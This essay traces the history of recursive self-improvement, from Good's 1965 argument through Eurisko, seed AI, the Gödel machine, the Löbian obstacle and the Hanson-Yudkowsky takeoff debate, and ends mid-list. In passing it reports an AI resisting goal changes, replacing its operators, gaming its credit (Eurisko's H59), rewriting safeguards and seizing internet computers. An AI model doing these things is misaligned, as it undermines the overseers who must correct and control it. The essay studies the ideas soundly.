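# Recursive self-improvement: from Good's 1965 essay to seed AI and automated AI research

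## Good's 1965 argument and its forerunners

An AI that is good at designing AI could help build a better one. The better one could then do the same, and the process could continue as long as each new system could contribute to the design of the next.

Three terms in this subject are easy to confuse. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is the process in which an AI's improvements to AI raise the ability to make further improvements, whether the system changes its own code or builds a separate successor. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term broadly enough to cover cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. An *intelligence explosion* is one possible result of RSI, a rapid and accelerating rise in machine intelligence. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above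 that level, by any route, and most of the debate about it concerns how long it would last. A laboratory that uses its AI tools to build slightly better ones has RSI but may never see an explosion. A takeoff could happen without RSI if human engineers brought AI well past human level on their own.

### The argument and its two gaps

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its classic form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. What follows from the definition takes him a single sentence, which breaks down into four steps:

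1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is fairly plausible. If people could design the first such machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on it, unless that machine is already at some upper limit. Step 4 has weaker support, because Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow but gave no reason beyond citing three of his own earlier pieces.

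One thing missing is the size of the gains. "Better" does not imply "better by as much each time". Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, the second 1.5, the third 1.75, with each gain half the last. Every machine improves on its predecessor, the loop never stops, and no machine ever reaches 2. An explosion needs gains that hold up from one round to the next, and nothing in the first three steps guarantees that. (The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with a premise meant to do this job.)

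The argument also leaves out how long it takes to design and build each new machine. If each machine is twice as good as the last, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten generations. That is ten months if each generation takes a month, or a century if each takes ten years. Ord calls this interval the *generation time* and thinks people who model RSI have neglected it.

Good did offer one number, an estimate of cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this guess, and it covers only the first step up from ordinary human ability, not the steps after that.

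Good's argument assumes a machine that outperforms every human at every intellectual task, so it doesn't address what would happen with a machine that could do only some parts of AI research well. Eliezer Yudkowsky later dropped that requirement with his idea of a "seed AI", which begins below human level.

### What people leave out when they quote Good

Quotations of the passage, including Ord's, often stop where machines leave human intelligence behind. In the next sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because it relies on the machine to solve the problem of controlling it. Good returned to the problem in 1970, arguing that being ready to switch off the power is not enough, since the machine could recommend who should operate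 it and later replace those operators with robots. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) reproduces the 1970 passage.

The essay also opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which is at odds with its later reputation as a warning. Good never argued for this claim at length. The closest he came was to estimate the machine's value. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than £100,000 million, and Good thought a million times that might not be extravagant for a machine that would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might instead become redundant.

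Good's technical expectations have held up better than one might expect from 1965. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, and need to be very good at using ordinary language. (He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.) But he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. This suggests he underestimated how hard the engineering was, but it doesn't affect the four steps of his argument, which concern what would happen once such a machine existed.

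### Machines that overtake and machines that design

The fear that machines will overtake people is about a century older than Good's essay, but the idea of machines designing better machines, which then do the same, is harder to find before him. In 1863 Samuel Butler warned, in a text that Muehlhauser quotes, that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world, and he proposed destroying all of them. But in Butler's account people make the improvements, as "we are daily giving them greater power". In 1951 Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. He imagined them sharpening their wits by talking to one another, which is a kind of learning, but he did not describe them designing their successors.

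Two different remarks by John von Neumann belong to this history. The famous one comes second-hand from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation about technological progress accelerating towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the recollection and judges that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. The remark therefore describes accelerating progress but doesn't mention machines that build better machines.

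Von Neumann's less famous remark is much closer to Good's argument. In lectures of 1949, which Muehlhauser also quotes, he described a critical size below which automata can only produce simpler automata. Above that size, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical chapter on self-reproducing machines, describes his aim as machines that pass on mutations and whose operations can grow more complex with each reproduction until they can solve difficult problems. This process is a feedback loop with a threshold, but it relies on heritable variation, whereas Good's relies on skill at design.

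Good had worked out his own version of the argument by December 1958, when he gave a lecture at IBM. In the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined using a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he said, and it would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Unlike the 1965 essay, the lecture also gives a reason to expect the change to be abrupt. Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size, so the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many superb ones would be very short. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. Contrary to his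 premise, AI systems proved useful in many ways long before anyone could have called them ultraintelligent.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, supplied an equation for the explosion, which neither of these texts contains. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined the moment when society could begin buying machines able to do the work of computer scientists, and asked how fast the combined community of people and machines would grow.

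Let c be the size of that community, with the human community counting as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Let R be the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units where R = 1 would buy a second community in one year at the starting price. He then made two assumptions:

- dc/dt = Rx. Money turns into researchers at the going price.
- d(ln x)/dt = ac. The larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff set a = 0.1733, so that a community of size 1 halves the price every four years, the trend he took for his own day.

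Together these give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. More researchers make computing cheaper, which makes it cheaper to add more researchers. Because c is squared, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff called this date the "infinity point". It arrives after about 4.6 years if R = 1, 11.1 years if R = 0.1 and 21.5 years if R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

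To put dates on this, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving brings that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1 and an infinity point about 11 years later, or 2036 if taken literally. But the calculation covers only hardware. Making the hardware think would also require a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff saw as the main bottleneck and for which he allowed 1 to 50 years.

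Solomonoff identified the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the critical assumption, and admitted that for technologies not yet discovered it rested only on faith based on past performance. Two other assumptions look at least as doubtful. The second equation has a community of twice the size cut costs twice as fast, which implies that researchers never duplicate one another's work and that discoveries never get harder to make. The equations also assume that every improvement turns into new machines at once, with no time needed to design chips or build factories. Solomonoff added, as an afterthought, a reason the equations might underestimate progress. He suspected that a machine with n times the capacity would do far more than n times the science, because its parts could share ideas in a way that separate people cannot.

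It is also odd that the machines in the model get cheaper and more numerous, but no individual machine gets smarter. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### The growth equation

Once c is large, the other terms in Solomonoff's equation hardly matter and it becomes dc/dt ≈ (a/2)c². This is one case of a simpler equation that later writers use constantly:

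dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is AI capability, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the *growth exponent*. Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p. In Solomonoff's case p is 2.

A worked example shows how much depends on p. Start with A = 1 and k = 0.1 a year.

| Growth exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Doublings keep getting slower |
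| p = 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential growth |
| p = 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | A becomes infinite at year 10 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and when p is exactly 1, they all take the same time. When p is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit in a finite time. For example, if p is 2 and the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, which comes to 10.

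All three rows contain a feedback loop. Even with p = 1/2, a more capable AI adds capability faster, in absolute terms, than a less capable one. The loop disappears only at p = 0, where the speed of progress doesn't depend on A. Evidence that AI helps to improve AI is therefore not enough to determine which row describes the world. Even if p is above 1, dramatic change may be far off. With p = 1.1 and the same k, the curve doesn't become infinite until year 100.

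Nobody should take the infinity as a forecast. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real one. In the example with p = 2, the tenth doubling takes under four days and the twentieth about five minutes. Long before then, some step that the equation omits, such as training a model or running an experiment, would limit the speed of improvement. More generally, Ord points out that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, no improvement per generation, however large, produces an infinity in finite time. The curve might still describe the early growth well. Capability rises a thousandfold by the tenth doubling, so an equation that held until then would have correctly described most of what people care about.

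Ord adds that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, the doubling time keeps shrinking but A stays finite at every date. The equation with a simple power of A cannot produce this kind of growth.

### Vinge's dates

By March 1993, when Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, addressed a NASA-sponsored symposium, "singularity" was starting to mean something looser than a vertical line on a graph. He used it for the point where "our models must be discarded", and he expected greater-than-human intelligence to bring it about, whether that intelligence arose in computers, in networks, in people closely linked to machines or through biology. He predicted that the technological means would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It had not happened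 when the thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

Vinge addressed the question of time, which Good had skipped. He argued that greater intelligence would drive faster progress, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy. Natural selection has to try things out in the world, whereas people can run through the possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines would speed this up again. The analogy makes one large jump in speed believable, but it gives much less reason to think that every later generation would arrive sooner than the one before, as a runaway requires.

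He also described what failure would look like. If people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, its performance would level off in the early 2000s, leaving them with very powerful machines that they could not improve further.

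## Seed AI and programs that rewrite themselves, 1976 to 2013

Before Vinge described how machine progress might level off, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had seen it happen to a program that could revise its own methods.

### Eurisko

Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford in 1976 described AM, the Automated Mathematician. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics (rules of thumb), such as looking for examples of any new concept, and let it run. AM arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. After about 200 discoveries its results began to worsen, and the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%, according to Johnson (1984) in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. By then AM was working on numbers, using heuristics that Lenat had written for sets.

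His remedy was to let a program work on its heuristics too. Eurisko, which he began in 1976, stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, so one heuristic could examine and alter another. Lenat (1983) describes one case in *EURISKO*. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise whatever succeeds often. Eurisko therefore made a copy of H12 with "or" in place of "and" in its test for relevance. The copy passed the test more often but was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake, then kept records of how they performed. One rule that survived was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. This is a small case of recursive self-improvement, because the program got better at making rules.

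Eurisko is better known for winning at Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko varied the design, simulated battles and drew rules from the results. After about 10,000 battles it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human entrants brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical match the opponent sank fifty of Eurisko's ships and lost nineteen of its own twenty. Eurisko won the national championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

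Lenat steered the program heavily. Every morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101, which made the first hit harmless.

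Eurisko's wins are good evidence that a program can find designs that people overlook, but weak evidence for recursive self-improvement, because most of what it learned from the battles was about ships and very little was about how to learn. One general rule did carry over to the second year: the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

Eurisko did much worse when it modified itself. Lenat had stored its control code in an editable form so that the program could improve it, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". Edits to its other code were mostly useless or harmful, with an occasional small gain in speed. One new heuristic, H59, soon reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000, but it did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Because the heuristics could rewrite any safeguard Lenat added, he had to protect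 a small layer of code from changes by the program.

### Why the gains ran out

Lenat first blamed the way he had written the heuristics. Early versions packed each one into two long blocks of code, and changing a piece at random nearly always broke it. Over six years he divided them into dozens of short, labelled parts, about three lines each, and changes to these parts began to produce useful heuristics again. But in mathematics, 500 hours of running produced only 11 valuable heuristics, none both powerful and specific to sets or numbers.

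Lenat later came to think that the main limit was knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees. They argued that a system learns faster the more it knows, and that both programs knew so little that they were still learning very slowly. This is a threshold argument, like Good's critical size, and it led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand until the system could learn mostly by itself. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) expected Cyc to reach that point around the end of 1994, and jokingly gave the date as September 1. It did not, and Cyc's staff went on entering knowledge by hand for decades.

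Haase, who had reimplemented parts of both programs, gave a more specific diagnosis in *Discovery Systems* (1987). For discovery to continue, the process that forms a program's concepts must also be able to use them as inputs. AM's step from lists to numbers did not meet this condition. It relied on a heuristic that recognised only a few fixed patterns in lists, and the resulting "numbers" had none of the structure it needed, so the heuristic could work only once. Haase's explanation is compatible with Lenat's, but it implies that adding knowledge would not have been enough.

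Outsiders could not easily check any of this because Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself, so for forty years most of the evidence about the program was his own account. In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, the programmer White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code had been found in a public archive of old Stanford files. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has since published a version that runs. If Lenat's account is right, Eurisko had the feedback loop, but each gain was harder to reach than the last, as in the slowing row of the growth table.

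### Seed AI

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), complained in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that other researchers had treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its self-modifying heuristics as a tool. He proposed a *seed AI*, which he defined in a 2000 announcement as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. He developed the idea at length in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). The requirement to understand its own code separates a seed AI from Eurisko, whose bugs Lenat attributed partly to the program's inadequate mastery of programming.

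Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI could begin below human level because programmers can plan ahead and evolution cannot. Evolution built a great deal of specialised machinery before it produced general intelligence. A human designer could build all the necessary parts in crude form, so that they worked together from the beginning as "a complete but imbecilic mind". In a mailing-list post of August 2001, Yudkowsky listed modest early goals, which were to get the parts working separately and then to have them together produce a single thought choreographed by the programmers.

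Yudkowsky also wrote that any intelligence such a system has, "no matter how primitive", becomes a tool for building more. This seems too strong, because a programmer with some skill is still no help if he adds more bugs than he removes. Eurisko was in that position with its control code. A seed AI may start well below human level, but its changes have to do more good than harm from the start.

Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of self-improvement. In *weak* self-improvement, the results accumulate while the improver stays the same. His example is human culture, in which people have accumulated writing, mathematics and science with brains that have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years. In *strong* self-improvement, each improvement makes the improver smarter, and the smarter improver makes the next one. The distinction is not sharp, because writing and mathematics also make people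 better at inventing things. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed, among other things, about how much it matters.

Self-modification alone doesn't make a program a seed AI. An optimizing compiler, for example, translates source code into machine code and makes the result run faster. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own source code, the result is a faster compiler that applies the same optimizations as before. Running the new compiler on the same source produces an identical copy, so the improvement stops after one round because the compiler has become faster but no better at optimizing.

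Yudkowsky divided the development of a seed AI into four stages, according to how much of the work the AI does. Human programmers drive the first stage, so early self-improvement would look much like ordinary software engineering with a slightly helpful tool. The AI's share of the work grows through the middle stages, and the AI drives the last one.

Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would follow from having a capable AI, rather than being an easy way to get one. In a February 2002 post, he guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it "Friendly", his term for an AI that reliably benefits people.

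Even so, his timetable was optimistic. *Boys Who Cried AI*, an unsigned archive of failed predictions, attributes to him a 2001 forecast that the institute's seed AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. That did not happen, and the institute moved from trying to build AI to studying how to make it safe. An old version of the LessWrong wiki's entry on seed AI, from the same period, suggested that neural networks might have a much harder time improving themselves than programs designed for the purpose. But neural networks now do a growing share of AI research. They help write the code that trains their successors, which doesn't require them to understand their own internal workings.

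### The Gödel machine

Eurisko had no reliable way to tell a good change to itself from a bad one. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict test for such changes in a design called the Gödel machine.

1. The machine runs an ordinary program for acting in the world, alongside a second program that searches for proofs.
2. It stores a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code (including the proof searcher) and whatever its designers know about the environment. It also stores a utility function U, such as the total reward it will receive over its lifetime.
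3. The searcher looks for a proof about some replacement program q, namely that E[U | switch to q now] > E[U | keep the current program]. E stands for the expected value.
4. If it finds such a proof, the machine switches to q, which may replace any part of it, even the proof searcher. Until then it leaves itself alone.

In step 3, keeping the current program includes continuing to search and perhaps finding something better than q. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, after accounting for the resources that further searching would use. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that it cannot accept a small gain now that prevents a larger expected one later. This conclusion holds only if the axioms are true.

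Suppose a Gödel machine sorts parcels. If a rewrite performs exactly the same steps in less time, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is an improvement. But if the rewrite is a new method for reading bad handwriting, whether it works better depends on handwriting the machine hasn't seen, and the axioms are unlikely to be enough for a proof. Most useful advances in machine learning are of this second sort, and people find out whether they work by trying them.

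A Gödel machine might also take impossibly long to find even a provable improvement, because the number of possible proofs grows explosively with their length. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some real improvements may be unprovable, and the machine would ignore them. The guarantee doesn't cover how often the machine improves, so a machine that never finds a proof still satisfies it. Schmidhuber and colleagues later worked on partial implementations, but nobody has built a full Gödel machine that made large gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is named after the Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs.

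### Reasons to improve and reasons not to

Schmidhuber's machine looks for improvements because he designed it to. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a goal-directed system would have reason to improve itself even if nobody had planned it. For example, an AI whose only goal is to win at chess would have reason to improve itself because a better version would win more games. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them.

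Omohundro used the same reasoning to argue that the system would protect its goals from change. Suppose an arsonist offered to alter a book-loving agent so that it enjoyed burning books. The altered agent would be content, but the agent would judge the offer by its present goals and see the result as a disaster. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as when a system's goals refer to the goals themselves. He also expected systems to guard against gaming their own measures of success, a problem he illustrated with Eurisko's credit-stealing heuristic.

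The argument establishes that the system has a motive, but not that it can act on it. It also assumes that the system has stable goals about the future and the ability to foresee what a change to itself would do. Eurisko had neither, and how well any particular AI fits this description is an empirical question.

Even where the assumptions hold, the two drives can conflict. If an agent cannot tell whether a smarter successor will share its goals, protecting those goals is a reason not to build the successor. The agent's designers face the same problem. Yudkowsky (2001) had already insisted in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that an AI's benevolence must not depend on its intelligence staying limited. This raises the question of how an agent could verify a successor smarter than itself.

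### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered agents that act only on proof. They found that such an agent cannot straightforwardly approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

Say that Agent 1 controls the valve on a water tank and must never let it overflow. It makes a move only after proving, in a formal system T, that the move is safe. It could hand the valve to Agent 2, a faster copy that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Agent 1 can't work out every move that Agent 2 will make (if it could, it would hardly need the help), so it has to reason in general terms:

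- Agent 2 will make a move only if T proves that the move is safe.
- If T proves that a move is safe, then it is safe.
- So every move that Agent 2 makes will be safe.

Agent 1 can establish the opening line by reading Agent 2's code, but it cannot establish the middle line in general. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □S → S, where □S means "T proves S", then T already proves S. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove □(0 = 1) → (0 = 1), and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. It can prove the middle line only for moves that it can prove safe anyway, so Agent 1 would have to check them one at a time, which defeats the purpose of handing over the valve.

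An obvious repair is to give Agent 1 a stronger system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. Agent 1 can then approve Agent 2, which uses plain T. But Agent 2 can only approve a successor with a system weaker than T. An agent that starts with ten of these extra assumptions can approve a chain of about ten successors, but each has less logical strength than the one before, which is the opposite of what a theory of self-improvement needs.

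The paper also describes a way for every generation to keep the same system, called parametric polymorphism. It adds to T a number κ, whose value the agents don't know, and a weaker rule of trust. If T proves something about κ, an agent may conclude only that it holds for κ − 1. Suppose the goal is that the tank doesn't overflow during the next κ steps. Agent 2 will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, from which Agent 1 may infer safety for κ − 1. Agent 1 itself checks the one step before the handover, so all κ steps are covered. The agents must, however, replace "never" with a finite horizon of unknown length. The method also doesn't explain why a reasoner should trust its own reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

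Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried using probabilities instead, also in 2013. They showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin, however small, though never exactly. No computer can carry out their construction in full. Extending the theory of self-trusting agents to ones that maximise expected utility in an uncertain world, as Omohundro's do, remained an open problem.

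The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise when developers improve an AI by testing it, because testing doesn't require a proof. But each test leaves some chance of error, and the risk accumulates over generations. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that they survive a hundred rewrites is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per rewrite would have to be about 0.01%.

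## The dispute over speed, 2008 to 2024

The theory of self-trusting agents does not cover how quickly an AI would produce successors, even if it could verify them. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about that speed in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book.

Yudkowsky predicted a *hard takeoff*, or "FOOM", in which AI would go from roughly human level to far above it within weeks or hours, too fast for people to respond. He also expected the takeoff to be *local*, with one project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson agreed that growth might become extremely fast, but he mainly disputed that it would be local.

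### Fizzle or runaway

Yudkowsky thought that steady natural selection had improved brains at a roughly constant or slightly rising rate, and that brains had then produced exponential or slightly faster growth in technology without changing themselves. An AI capable of strong self-improvement, he argued, would use such gains to improve its own thinking.

He compared the change to reinvesting money. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 after three years if the owner spends the interest, but the total grows exponentially if the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds. An AI feeds its gains back through several layers at once, so Yudkowsky thought it should "either flatline or blow up". Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Eurisko and the self-optimizing compiler had flatlined. He expected programmers to improve an AI by hand until each of its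 own improvements led to enough further ones to keep the process going. A sudden gain in computing power, perhaps from taking over poorly defended computers on the internet, might also bring it to that point.

His main reason for expecting runaway improvement, once an AI was good enough, was human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it did not slow sharply as it approached human intelligence, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size. This is decent evidence that there was no barrier just below the human level, but weaker evidence about what lies above that level or about machines that work differently from brains.

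A bigger problem with the claim that there is little room in between is that a slow takeoff doesn't require p to be exactly 1, which is indeed a narrow target in the growth equation. If p is slightly above or below 1, growth can look gradual for decades, and even at exactly 1 the constant k determines whether a doubling takes a week or a century. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds people can keep up with are a small part of all possible speeds, much as livable temperatures are a small part of the range found in the universe. Phil Goetz, a commenter, pointed out that an AI starts on the human timescale, because people do the early work and the human economy builds its parts. Goetz seems right. A takeoff begins at the speed of human research and has to depart from there, so its speed is not a random draw from all possible speeds.

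Goetz also thought that diminishing returns would be severe. He argued that knowledge builds on itself only as long as people keep taking it into new fields. People who stay with one problem, such as making faster chips, need exponentially growing resources to maintain the same output, and he thought the same would apply to an AI that works only on improving itself. Yudkowsky replied that history nearly ruled out a law of diminishing returns strong enough to matter, and asked what else could slow an AI down. Bureaucracy and similar obstacles slow human growth, but he attributed them to stupidity and conflicting interests, which he thought an AI wouldn't share. Goetz didn't object to calling FOOM probable, but he wanted equations with specific numbers before anyone called it "almost inevitable", and nobody in the debate had such equations.

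### Growth eras and Engelbart

Hanson based his view on economic history. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) had modeled two million years of world output as a few eras of steady exponential growth, each about a hundred times faster than the last. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives a doubling time of about 250,000 years for hunter-gatherers and 900 years for farmers. Hanson put it at about 15 years for the industrial economy. The two transitions therefore sped up growth by factors of roughly 250 and 60, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. *Testing My Growth Model* similarly forecasts that within a century or so, the world economy would shift, in under five years, to doubling every month or faster.

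Two transitions are a very small sample, and the data on the earliest eras are poor. But if the pattern holds, it describes a whole economy speeding up, with no single firm in control. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread the gains more evenly than the origin of life did because information leaked more easily between competitors.

To illustrate his point about locality, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to develop a set of tools in secret, using each to improve the others, until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He thought that Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of personal computing, had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start of many years with the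 most powerful invention of the century. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and the tools never seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. Better tools made the team slightly faster at engineering, but not by enough to sustain further rounds of improvement. Hanson objected that if recursion just means having a feedback loop, it is either present or absent, and "not enough" makes no sense. That was a fair complaint about the terminology, but the degree of recursion can be defined precisely as how much faster the next improvement comes once the tools are better. Engelbart's case shows that a loop can exist and have very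 little effect, but not that an AI's loop would be equally weak, because Engelbart could improve his engineers' tools but not the engineers themselves.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky used chip design to show the difference between a weak loop and a strong one. Chip engineers already use computers, but he guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or later would change their 18-month doubling time by only a month or so.

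Now suppose that the engineers are software, running on the chips they design, and that the rest of the economy runs on those chips too. Each doubling of chip speed still takes 18 months of work as the engineers experience it. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, at which point the speed is infinite.

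This calculation makes the engineers wait for a full doubling before they get any faster. If they benefit from each small gain immediately, and y is the number of months of work they have experienced after t calendar months, then

dy/dt = 2^(y/18)

The solution becomes infinite at t = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The first doubling now takes 13 months instead of 18, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. This is the growth equation with p = 2, as in Solomonoff's model. Temporary delays would also be shorter. If chips stopped improving for what felt like ten years to engineers running 64 times faster than people, less than two calendar months would pass.

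The halving series predates the debate. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky in which the doubling time starts at two years, then falls to one year, six months and so on. By 2008 Yudkowsky considered this way of thinking "horrifyingly naive" and had marked the essay as obsolete.

He didn't think the chip example was realistic either. It assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the engineers, and it involves only faster minds, whereas he cared more about smarter ones. Hanson added that it left out what even the simplest economic growth models usually include.

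### What each side has conceded

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and within days surpassed versions that had studied human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, because one laboratory had pulled ahead with a fairly simple program that didn't need centuries of accumulated human skill. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. Since people had designed the improvements, he concluded that something resembling FOOM doesn't require self-improvement. That supports his forecast but makes his original argument for it less important. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because its rules are exact and a program can practise without limit.

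Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, went further in 2022. He now thought that people might fumble their way to an AI capable of drastic things before it had improved itself much. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had earlier confused the threshold for runaway self-improvement with other critical thresholds. He still expected sudden jumps in ability.

Hanson has conceded less. He had expected software copies of human brains to arrive before other AI of comparable ability, and the progress of neural networks makes that order look unlikely. His position on locality has held up better. By 2024 several companies had models of broadly similar ability, and useful methods spread quickly between them. In 2023 he still rejected a local takeoff because he thought it required too many things to happen together: one system must find a far better way to improve itself, its rivals must lack anything similar,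 and its owners must fail to notice. The record up to 2024 fits this view, though Yudkowsky's prediction concerned AI systems more capable than any that existed then.

### Making the argument precise

Chalmers tried to replace the informal argument with premises that a critic could accept or reject one by one. Unless some "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop:

1. AI as intelligent as an average person will exist within centuries.
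2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Within further decades, there will be AI whose lead over the cleverest person is as large as that person's lead over a mouse.

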